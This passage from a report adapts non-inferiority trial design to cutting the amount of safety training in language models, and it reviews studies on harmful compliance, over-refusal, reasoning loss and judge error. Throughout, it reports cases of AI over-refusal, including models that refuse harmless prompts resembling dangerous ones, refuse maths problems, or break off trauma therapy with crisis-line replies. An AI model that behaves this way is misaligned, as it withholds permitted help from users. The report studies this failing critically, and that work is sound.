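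The comparison between 20,000 and 60,000 examples is cleaner because the training method was the same. The 60,000-example model was safer on all three test sets, both in the main results and when Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, Qwen2-7B, although they argue that more data does not necessarily mean better safety. The extra data lowered general ability by about 8 points in both models. A trial arm with the lighter training would therefore have kept substantially more general ability but been meaningfully less safe.

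They also found that the useful amount of data depends on the type of harm. Some requests have a harmful intent but contain no dangerous facts, and for these the benefit of extra examples faded after about 3,000. Other requests are dangerous because of a fact, and on these the models were still improving as the number of examples approached 100,000. For example, a model can't recognise a question that uses heroin's chemical name unless it knows what the name refers to. If a developer cut the safety data evenly across all topics, most of the lost protection could be in topics that depend on this kind of knowledge.

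### An experiment with 600 to 1,800 examples

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a medical dose-finding study in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They trained it on seven different amounts of safety data and tested each resulting version on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

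The last column treats the version with 1,800 examples as the heavier arm. The intervals are rough calculations from the published percentages.

| Safety examples | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal | Protection lost against 1,800 examples, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% | 2.05 (1.2 to 2.9) |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% | 1.15 (0.5 to 1.8) |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% | 0.30 (−0.3 to 0.9) |
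| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% | 0.15 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% | 0.10 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% | 0.00 (−0.5 to 0.5) |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% | – |

Protection levels off as safety training examples are added. The number of harmful answers fell from 55 to 20 between 600 and 1,000 examples, but the next 800 examples removed only six more. With an illustrative margin of 1 point, the version with 1,000 examples would be non-inferior, but the version with 800 would not.

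But a de-escalation trial also has to show a benefit, and these figures don't show one. Over-refusal was 13.0% with 1,000 examples and 12.2% with 1,800. The rough interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 4.9. Training on the smaller set would have saved the developer 800 examples and some computing time, but users would have met about as many unnecessary refusals. Even the version with 600 examples refused only four fewer of the 500 harmless prompts than the version with 1,800.

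One explanation is that the first few hundred examples cause most of the over-refusal, in which case removing the last few hundred won't help. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no version without safety examples. It also had too few harmless prompts to detect a fall of 2 or 3 points. The harmful test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, so protection against unfamiliar attacks might take more examples to level off.

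Extra training of another kind did reduce over-refusal. Li and colleagues took the version with 1,200 safety examples and added 1,200 harmless requests that looked dangerous, each with a suitable answer. Over-refusal fell from 12.0% to 1.4% (53 fewer refusals among 500 harmless prompts), while the harmful compliance rate rose from 0.85% to 1.10% (five more harmful answers among 2,000 harmful prompts). If a developer's main complaint is over-refusal, heavier training with better-chosen examples may work better than lighter training.

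In the same study, Li and colleagues also tested much larger cuts by comparing three full safety datasets with random samples of 2,400 examples from each. They used two models and kept the training settings the same. The table shows percentages averaged over several tests, with the sample's result first and the full dataset's second.

| Dataset (full size) | Model | Harmful compliance, sample → full | Over-refusal, sample → full |
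|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | Llama 3.1 | 2.3% → 2.0% | 52.1% → 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | Qwen3.5 | 5.1% → 2.8% | 35.4% → 40.4% |
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | Llama 3.1 | 3.1% → 2.5% | 47.8% → 50.7% |
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | Qwen3.5 | 4.2% → 3.9% | 35.3% → 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | Llama 3.1 | 17.7% → 10.8% | 36.8% → 28.5% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | Qwen3.5 | 10.2% → 10.1% | 33.2% → 28.5% |

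The two TRIDENT datasets contain only safety examples. Cutting them by about nine-tenths reduced protection by 0.3 to 2.3 points. It also reduced over-refusal in three of the four comparisons, by 2 to 5 points. Lighter training therefore had a benefit, but it was small for such a large cut, and the largest reduction in over-refusal came with the largest loss of protection.

WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that look dangerous. Training on the full dataset made both models refuse fewer harmless requests than training on the sample did, and it protected at least as well.

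### Protection that extra data may add later

Protection did not level off in every experiment. Guan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. Harmful compliance kept falling as they increased the training set from 100 pairs to 63,094. Their test was harder than a set of plain requests because each prompt included an instruction designed to suppress refusals. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training updates rather than the extra pairs, but the result suggests that a thousand or so examples may not always be enough.

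Extra safety data may also have a benefit that doesn't show up in tests run right after safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the share of safety examples and tested each model after safety training and again after further training on other material. A larger share improved safety on both tests, but safety on the later test improved faster as the share grew. At very high shares, safety on the first test stopped improving meaningfully and the models became less useful.

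Two arms could therefore look equal when tested and differ after the next round of training. The loss of safety can be large. The models that Guan and colleagues trained with preference pairs gave harmful help in 2.7% of cases when requests were disguised as role-play. After further training on 20,000 harmless examples, they did so in 43.6%. The breast cancer trials had a similar timing problem, since many recurrences came after the fifth year. A developer who plans more training after the safety stage, or lets customers fine-tune the model, should repeat the comparison after that training.

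### Changing the target: safe completions

OpenAI changed what it rewards during safety training but kept the amount of training the same. Under refusal training, its models learned to either comply with a request or refuse it. The newer method, safe-completion training, adds a middle option, in which the model gives general guidance without the dangerous details. If even that would be unsafe, the model refuses, gives a brief reason and offers an alternative.

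A model can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by helping in another way, such as suggesting something safer. The safety score depends on how serious a violation is, so a borderline answer loses some of its reward and an answer with a severe violation loses all of it.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing. The model used to refuse requests that came too close to asking for advice or instructions. The new policy lets it give a broad overview, such as the methods car thieves commonly use, as long as the answer doesn't make a crime materially easier.

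In their controlled comparison of the two methods, Yuan and colleagues sorted the roughly 9,000 ChatGPT prompts by apparent intent. "Dual-use" means the request could be innocent or harmful.

| Intent | Safety compared with refusal training | Helpfulness of the safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain |
| Malicious | Similar overall, slightly worse on illicit acts | Gain of more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 |

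The improvement on dual-use prompts makes sense because a model trained only to comply or refuse must base that choice on the user's apparent intent, and it answers in full when the intent seems innocent. In the paper's example, o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, refused a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the wording sounded suspicious, but gave the technical details when the same question was worded like an engineering problem.

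Much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts could come from more useful refusals. A flat refusal scores 1 on the scale, while a refusal with safety information scores 2 and one with a concrete alternative can score 3.

The new model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the refusal-trained model's. In the human evaluation, the share of its answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were about equally safe, and the new one scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

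The paper sets no margin for how much lost protection would be acceptable, so it bases its claim of "similar" safety on averages with standard errors. A standard error shows only how precise an estimate is.

Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the older model. If this comparison used all 2,000 prompts in the evaluation, a rough 95% interval for the change in unsafe answers is −5 to −1 percentage points, so the new model would meet any non-inferiority margin. The reviewers worked without OpenAI's policy, which is useful because the new policy permits some answers that the old one did not.

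But that result combines benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. A gain on dual-use prompts could hide a loss on malicious ones, where the automated scoring found a small regression. OpenAI would have needed a separate margin and analysis for malicious prompts to show non-inferiority on them.

### The wording of the examples

Smaller changes to the training answers can also have a large effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that state a refusal, answers that give only the reasons against the request, and answers with both. Models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests, whether they trained on 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples.

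*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) kept the safety rules the same and changed how the training answers expressed them. Each of the four versions had 130 examples and 100 updates. The first used a plain list of rules. The second turned the rules into the commandments of an invented religion, and the third added examples in which the model reflects on its identity and beliefs. The fourth had no religious or identity language and used a more direct, professional style.

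Zhang tested three small models on 320 requests they were supposed to refuse. The average refusal rate rose from 56.0% before the extra training to 59.4% with the plain rules, 60.4% with the added reflections, 62.7% with the religious version and 75.1% with the direct style. When Zhang repeated the religious and direct versions on one model with different random starting points, the results changed by about 1 percentage point or less, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the gap.

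A trial that changed both the amount of data and the writing style could therefore mislead. If the lighter arm used the more direct style, it might match or beat the heavier arm and make the missing examples seem unnecessary.

Only part of the increase in refusals reflects better protection against dangerous help. A quarter of the test requests involved reproducing copyrighted material. For one model, Qwen2.5, the refusal rate on these requests rose from 10% to 52.5%, which accounts for about 34 of its 47 additional refusals. Another model, Gemma 3, sometimes asked for more context instead of refusing, and Zhang counted some of these replies as refusals.

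Zhang argues that over-refusal can't explain the improvement, because all four versions scored almost the same on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But those tests consist of ordinary exam questions, which a model can answer well even if it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang did not test the models on such requests, so over-refusal could still explain some of the improvement.

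## Measuring what heavier safety training costs

A model with lighter safety training can protect as well as one with heavier training and still be worse to use. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, on either 1,000 safety examples or 10 from the same dataset. The average safety score was 98.4% with 1,000 examples and 98.2% with 10. By a rough calculation, the 10-example version would have met a 2-point margin on protection. But it would have failed a de-escalation trial because it refused 70% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 51% for the 1,000-example version.

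A lighter arm's benefit is limited to avoiding the drawbacks of the training it leaves out. Before running a trial, a developer needs to know how large each drawback is and where it comes from.

### How training produces over-refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* attributes over-refusal to the wording of the training data. Harmful requests usually contain harmless words too. One example in the paper is a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model that learns to refuse this request also learns to link its harmless wording, such as "steps", "filing cabinet" and "office", with refusal. The paper calls such wording a refusal trigger.

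To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. The burglary request, for example, became a question about how to get documents from an office cabinet legally. Before safety training, an open model refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71% when general harmless examples were given most of the weight in training. The refusal rate fell to 45% for the loosest paraphrases, as expected if the wording caused the refusals.

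The effect spread well beyond requests about filing cabinets. After training that included about 22,000 general harmless examples, the same model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When the researchers replaced those examples with 248 that reused the triggers, it refused 1%, but its compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. These figures are extreme, partly because the researchers started with "uncensored" models that had almost no tendency to refuse. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify answers.

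Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, looked for the cause in the training process itself. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt $x$, its chance of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes too:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ measures how strongly an update on one prompt affects the model's output on another. Lu and colleagues found that $K$ was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process" (which asks how to stop a computer program). It stayed high throughout training, so refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. When trained with 1,000 refusals among 20,000 general examples, two of their three models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of the harmless lookalikes passed 20%.

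This is discouraging for the simplest kind of de-escalation, which is to stop the training early. If the two refusal rates rise together, stopping early will probably lower both, so the lighter arm will lose protection as it reduces over-refusal. Lu and colleagues instead added a stage before safety training to teach the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They report less over-refusal with protection largely intact. However, one of their five over-refusal tests, XSTest, also supplied prompts for the extra stage.

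### Why studies of the same dataset disagree

Xie and colleagues drew their 10 examples from STAR-1, a dataset that shows how much a small amount of safety training can do. Wang, Tu and colleagues (*STAR-1*, 2025) narrowed about 41,000 harmful requests to exactly 1,000, each paired with an answer reasoned from a written safety policy. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

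*SAVeR²* reports that this kind of training increased over-refusal in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the rate rose from 3% to 30% with STAR-1 and to 61% with another method, RealSafe-R1. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a STAR-1 model refusing a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

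*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes STAR-1 as having a low over-refusal rate. The table shows XSTest results from three studies.

| Study | Model | Before STAR-1 | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.4% | 14.4% |
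| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 4.4% | 13.2% |

Wu and colleagues used models twice as large, which may be better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. They also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the training may have had a weaker effect. Their 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave safe answers to only 57% of disguised attacks after STAR-1. Their scoring rule does not explain the low figures, because counting partial refusals as refusals would raise the refusal rate.

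The choice of benchmark also made the increase look smaller. Wu and colleagues averaged XSTest with OKTest, on which the DeepSeek model's refusal rate rose only from 15.3% before STAR-1 to 15.7% afterwards. "Low" meant low relative to other methods, one of which averaged 22% to 23%. On Qwen3-14B, over-refusal on XSTest tripled.

A developer can't use somebody else's model to determine how much heavier safety training increases over-refusal in its own. It should first measure over-refusal in its own heavier-training arm and, if possible, in a laboratory version without safety training. If the two rates are nearly the same, lighter training can reduce over-refusal very little.

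### The safety tax on reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Each DirectRefusal answer has a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal. SafeChain examples include long reasoning before the answer. They measured reasoning accuracy as the average over three tests of maths and science.

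| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. With another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers.

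AIME 2024, one of the three reasoning tests, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 13% represents 8 problems. The fall from 92% to 49% on 500 maths problems is much stronger evidence. The experiment compared equal amounts of two kinds of data, so it can't show whether scores would have fallen less with a smaller amount.

Xie and colleagues did vary the amount of safety training. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal, its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with the smallest set to 16.4% with the largest. But the over-refusal results were almost the same with 10 examples (48%) as with 1,000 (50%). A lighter arm could therefore reason much better than a heavier one and still refuse about as many harmless requests.

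The drop in reasoning scores also depends on the training settings. Wang and colleagues report that training on STAR-1 lowered average reasoning scores by only about 1 point, whereas Xie and colleagues measured a fall from 57.8% to 40.7% with the same 1,000 examples. Xie and colleagues used a different model and a learning rate five times higher, which makes each update change the model more. Huang and colleagues used the same high rate. Some of the drop in these experiments may come from the unusually high learning rate, and a developer might avoid that part by lowering it.

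### Reducing the costs without lighter training

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training lowers reasoning accuracy because other models usually write the safety examples, in a style unlike that of the model being trained. They had the model rewrite each example in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Its reasoning accuracy before safety training was 57.8%.

| Dataset | Reasoning accuracy, original → rewritten | Safe answers, original → rewritten |
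|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% → 48.7% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% → 44.1% | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% → 42.3% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost reasoning with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT and little with STAR-1. But with DirectRefusal, it also lowered the share of safe answers to disguised harmful requests, from 98.8% to 91.2% in one model and from 91.6% to 82.0% in a larger one. A developer who accepted a drop of at most 2 points would have to reject rewriting in both models.

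*SAVeR²* describes a method that changes the training updates. At each step, it calculates the change to the model's weights that would most improve safety ($g_s$) and the change that would most improve reasoning ($g_r$). If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose there are only two weights, the reasoning update is $g_r = (1, 0)$, and the safety update is $g_s = (-1, 2)$. The safety update would push the first weight the wrong way for reasoning, so the method changes the safety update to $(0, 2)$. If the two updates don't conflict, the method leaves the safety update unchanged.

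The method also mixes reasoning problems into the training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44% to 93%, while general ability fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. The correction to the updates seems to explain only part of why ability held up. Without it, the model still scored 90.6% on one maths test, compared with 93.1% for the full method.

Over-refusal averaged 47.7% over three tests, up from 4.7% before safety training, even though the reasoning loss had almost disappeared. Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal to 22.3%, but the safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added up to 915 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to STAR-1. The share of harmless XSTest prompts their models answered rose from 69% to 78%, but the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

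These results weaken the case for lighter training, especially as a way to prevent reasoning loss. A developer that can remove most of the side effects by changing the training data or the weight updates has less reason to accept any loss of protection. It should make those repairs first and use the repaired version as the heavier arm, because otherwise the lighter arm may do better only because the heavier one was trained on badly written examples. The repairs take more work and sometimes more training. They have worked much better against reasoning loss than against over-refusal, so over-refusal is the stronger reason to try a lighter arm.

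### Harm to people in therapy

Caution can hurt users in ways that a refusal rate doesn't capture. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models as therapists in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient retells a traumatic memory and stays with the distress until it becomes more bearable. A therapist who interrupts to soothe the patient can undermine the treatment.

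The models replied to 250 moments from simulated therapy sessions, and three judge models scored the replies. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress. The table shows the average score for therapeutic appropriateness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the number of moments at each level of severity.

| Model | Routine (12) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
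| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

In one session, a patient relived a car crash. The reference reply asked only for a distress rating, which kept the patient in the memory. Qwen told the patient that they were safe and suggested slow breathing. Gemini did much the same and mentioned a crisis line. The judges flagged 274 replies for bringing up crisis services at the wrong moment, only 2 of them from Sonnet. Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency in 49 cases, and it told one patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow instructions from the authorities at the scene.

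BN and colleagues also gave the models 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question distorted thoughts. When they made some of the exercises more severe, one model's completion rate fell from 92% to 71%.

The steep drop at imminent risk is based on six moments. At least one of them was the hostage memory, so the label didn't always mean the patient was in present danger. The judges also disagreed about what was appropriate. All three gave the same verdict only 53% of the time, and the strictest averaged 0.52 while the most lenient averaged 0.90. The near-crisis results are more reliable because they come from 175 moments.

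BN and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, which is plausible because such training often rewards offering reassurance and crisis numbers. But they had no versions of the models without safety training to compare. Sonnet has also had safety training and did far better than the others, so the kind of training, or the model's general ability, may matter more than the amount. A de-escalation trial could settle this for a particular model by giving both arms the same therapy sessions.

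### Unequal costs across languages

Over-refusal tests are mostly in English, but safety training may reduce helpfulness more for people who use other languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested four large open models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. It used 300 harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in each language and compared each model with a copy that had no safety training. A judge model chose the more helpful of the two answers to each prompt, and the paper measured the loss in helpfulness as the share of prompts on which the judge chose the copy's answer.

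Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Most of the models gained about as much safety in Chinese as in English but lost more helpfulness. Many of the other results showed both a larger loss of helpfulness and a smaller safety gain than in English. Qwen3-32B seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there. A small loss is therefore a good result only if the safety gain in the same language is not also small.

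Refusals explained most of the gap between languages on the hardest set of prompts. On the other two sets, the models refused at similar rates in every language, yet the loss of helpfulness still differed. When both versions answered, the safety-trained one often gave less practical detail or covered less of the subject, which a trial that counted only refusals would have missed.

### Specifying the cost outcome

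The main cost outcome should usually be over-refusal, with a superiority test and a set of harmless requests that reflects real use. XSTest is useful for finding problems, but few people send a model nothing except suspicious-looking questions. If $w$ is the share of harmless requests that look dangerous, the overall rate is

$$c = w\,c_{\text{lookalike}} + (1-w)\,c_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose 1% of harmless requests look dangerous, and lighter training cuts refusals of these from 36% to 20% without affecting the rest. The refusal rate falls by 16 percentage points for requests that look dangerous, but by only 0.16 points for all harmless requests. That may still be worthwhile, since a service with 100 million harmless requests a day would refuse 160,000 fewer. The developer should know whether the figure it reports covers all harmless requests or only those that look dangerous.

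The test should also include ordinary requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) used 500 everyday requests and found that one method improved protection but also refused many more of them. The developer can sample both kinds of request from real conversations and have people confirm that each is harmless before either arm answers it. The sample should cover the languages the developer's customers use, with enough prompts in each to report a separate result.

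The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a refusal, including borderline cases where the model declines and then answers anyway, or offers an alternative nobody asked for. To find answers that aren't refusals but give too little detail, reviewers can compare the two arms' replies without knowing which arm each came from. The count should exclude refusals by a separate classifier that screens requests, because changing the model's training won't remove them.

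The developer should also run capability tests to check that the lighter arm hasn't become worse at reasoning. These tests need at least hundreds of problems, since one problem on a 30-problem AIME set moves the score by 3.3 points. The developer should compare the arms' raw scores rather than their safety taxes, because the usual definition of the tax counts any improvement as zero. If the developer tried lighter training because of reasoning loss, reasoning should be the main side effect measured, with over-refusal as the check.

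The developer has to name the primary cost measure before the trial. With three independent cost measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to improve by luck is about 7%. Specialist tests, such as the therapy sessions, can be secondary outcomes unless the model is meant for that work.

Several of these papers merge protection and side effects into a single score, which can hide a dangerous model. In *SAVeR²*, a model trained on SafeChain refused only 2% of harmless requests but responded safely to 59% of harmful ones. It earned a better combined score than a model that responded safely to 99% of harmful requests but refused 48% of harmless ones. A de-escalation trial has to judge the two results separately, so that fewer refusals can't make up for a loss of protection beyond the margin.

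## Measuring protection and checking that the test can detect its loss

The harmful compliance rate measures how often a model gives harmful answers, but developers want to prevent harm to people. The rate is therefore a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or easier to measure. Cancer trials do the same when they track whether tumours shrink because counting deaths would take years. Measurement needs extra care in a non-inferiority trial because many faults make two versions of a model look more alike than they are, and the lighter arm passes if it looks similar enough to the heavier one.

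### From a harmful answer to real harm

A harmful answer hurts someone only if several other things happen. The answer has to be correct and give the user something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere. The user also has to be able to act on it, decide to do so, and not be stopped. Roughly:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \cdot p \cdot u \cdot d$$

Here $N$ is the number of harmful requests, $p$ is the harmful compliance rate, $u$ is the share of harmful answers that cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, and $d$ is the average damage per such answer. A standard safety test measures only $p$.

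Suppose each arm receives 100,000 harmful requests and complies with 3% of them, giving 3,000 harmful answers. If the heavier arm's answers are vague, perhaps 1 in 1,000 leads to harm, for a total of 3 cases. If the lighter arm's answers are detailed, it might be 4 in 1,000, for a total of 12. A test that compares compliance rates would show no loss of protection, even though the lighter arm caused four times as much harm.

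Researchers also disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, asked human labellers to rate how far an answer complied with a harmful request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. These ratings are a sensible way to check whether a model has learned to refuse, but they give little information about $u$.

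### What trials with people add

Researchers can study more of the chain with a human uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials. One of its principles is construct validity, which means that an outcome should capture the ability that matters and not only a narrow substitute that is easy to score.

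METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one organiser's lessons from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted basic molecular biology lab tasks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The models seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether participants completed the three core tasks. Yet OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions.

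The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help, because a non-significant result never does. It may also have underestimated how much they can help, since 40% of participants never uploaded an image, and doing so might have helped them find mistakes. The models tested are now well over a year old, and today's are much more capable.

For a de-escalation trial, researchers could give some participants the model with heavier safety training and others the model with lighter training. But if 5% of participants succeeded with either model, a trial of 153 people would estimate the difference in success rates with a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either side, far too wide to rule out a 2- or 3-point loss of protection. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, during which four new frontier models came out.

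The harmful compliance rate will therefore usually have to remain the main outcome. Occasional uplift trials can check whether this rate tracks what people can do with a model's help, and the METR post proposes running them perhaps twice a year. These trials need careful supervision, because participants who secretly use another chatbot make the groups more alike.

### Scoring how serious each failure is

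Two arms can give the same number of harmful answers but differ in how dangerous those answers are. Suppose each arm gives 40 harmful answers to 2,000 harmful prompts, a harmful compliance rate of 2%. If 4 of those answers are serious in the heavier arm and 20 are serious in the lighter arm, the lighter arm has given five times as many serious answers at the same compliance rate.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for ways to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Its four axes are a useful list of what a simple count of bypasses leaves out.

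| Axis | What it measures | How two arms with equal rates could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the help takes an attacker beyond existing tools | One arm repeats textbook facts and the other does expert work |
| Breadth | How many different harmful tasks the same method works on | One arm fails on a single topic and the other on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack | One arm's failures are usable only by someone very skilled with language models |
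| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | One arm fails only after months of specialist work and the other almost at once |

The first axis can apply to a single answer. The other three mostly describe a weakness, so they suit the findings of a red team (people who try to make the model misbehave).

The developer should write the scoring rules before anyone sees the results. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this for errors by AI agents that work with medical records. The rules put a drug dose ten times too high in the top category, which covers permanent harm and death, and a dose ten times too low one category below. No clinician had reviewed the categories, but a developer could easily ask specialists to check its own.

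A trial should report serious failures as a separate outcome with a stricter limit. If the developer combines all failures into one weighted average, a fall in minor failures can cancel out a rise in serious ones. The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test of this size.

### How judge errors shrink a difference

People can't read every answer in a large trial, so developers use judge models. A judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some harmful answers and it flags some harmless ones. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of harmless answers it correctly clears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula that links the true rate to the one the judge reports. With $p$ as the true harmful compliance rate, it is

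$$p_{\text{measured}} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,p + (1 - q_0)$$

Suppose a judge catches 70% of harmful answers and clears 95% of harmless ones, and the true harmful compliance rate is 3% in the heavier arm and 7% in the lighter arm. On average, the judge would report the following per 1,000 answers:

| | Heavier arm | Lighter arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 30 | 70 | 40 |
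| Harmful answers the judge catches | 21 | 49 | 28 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags by mistake | 48.5 | 46.5 | −2 |
| Total the judge reports as harmful | 69.5 | 95.5 | 26 |

The true loss of protection is 4 percentage points, but the measured loss is 2.6 because the judge's errors multiply the difference by $0.70 + 0.95 - 1 = 0.65$. If the margin is 3 points, the lighter arm should fail, but its measured loss is below the margin.

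More prompts make this worse because they narrow the interval around 2.6, which is the wrong number. The lighter arm would wrongly pass in about 7% of trials with 2,000 prompts per arm, about 54% with 40,000, and about 90% with 100,000.

In a superiority trial, the same errors would make a real improvement harder to find, so researchers have a reason to fix them. A developer who wants the lighter arm to pass a non-inferiority trial has less reason to look for mistakes, because careless measurement makes passing more likely.

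### How accurate judges are

Some judges are much worse than the one in the example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. One was a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, and the other three were small general-purpose models given short instructions. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published results.

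| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers cleared | How a true 4-point difference would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 3.3 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 0.2 points |

The last judge would barely detect even a large loss of protection. These general-purpose judges are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current frontier model would probably do much better. But the table shows why a developer can't assume that a judge works just because its verdicts look sensible. The two Qwen judges were usually right when they called an answer harmful, but they missed most of the harmful answers.

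A judge's accuracy can also change with the material it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels, on answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. The judges' performance often fell close to chance when the model, attack or topic changed. Most developers should expect better performance on ordinary prompts, because the study labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful answers that first judge missed.

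The paper provides a set of requests on which judges are more consistent. A developer could use this set to reduce noise, but a trial limited to easily judged requests would not test protection on subtler topics, such as propaganda.

### Correcting the judge

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the calculation. Lee and colleagues use

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_{\text{measured}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

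In the example, this correction turns the measured 9.55% back into 7% and the difference of 2.6 points back into 4. With 2,000 prompts per arm, it also widens the confidence interval from 0.9–4.3 points to about 1.4–6.6 points, and the developer still has to add the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

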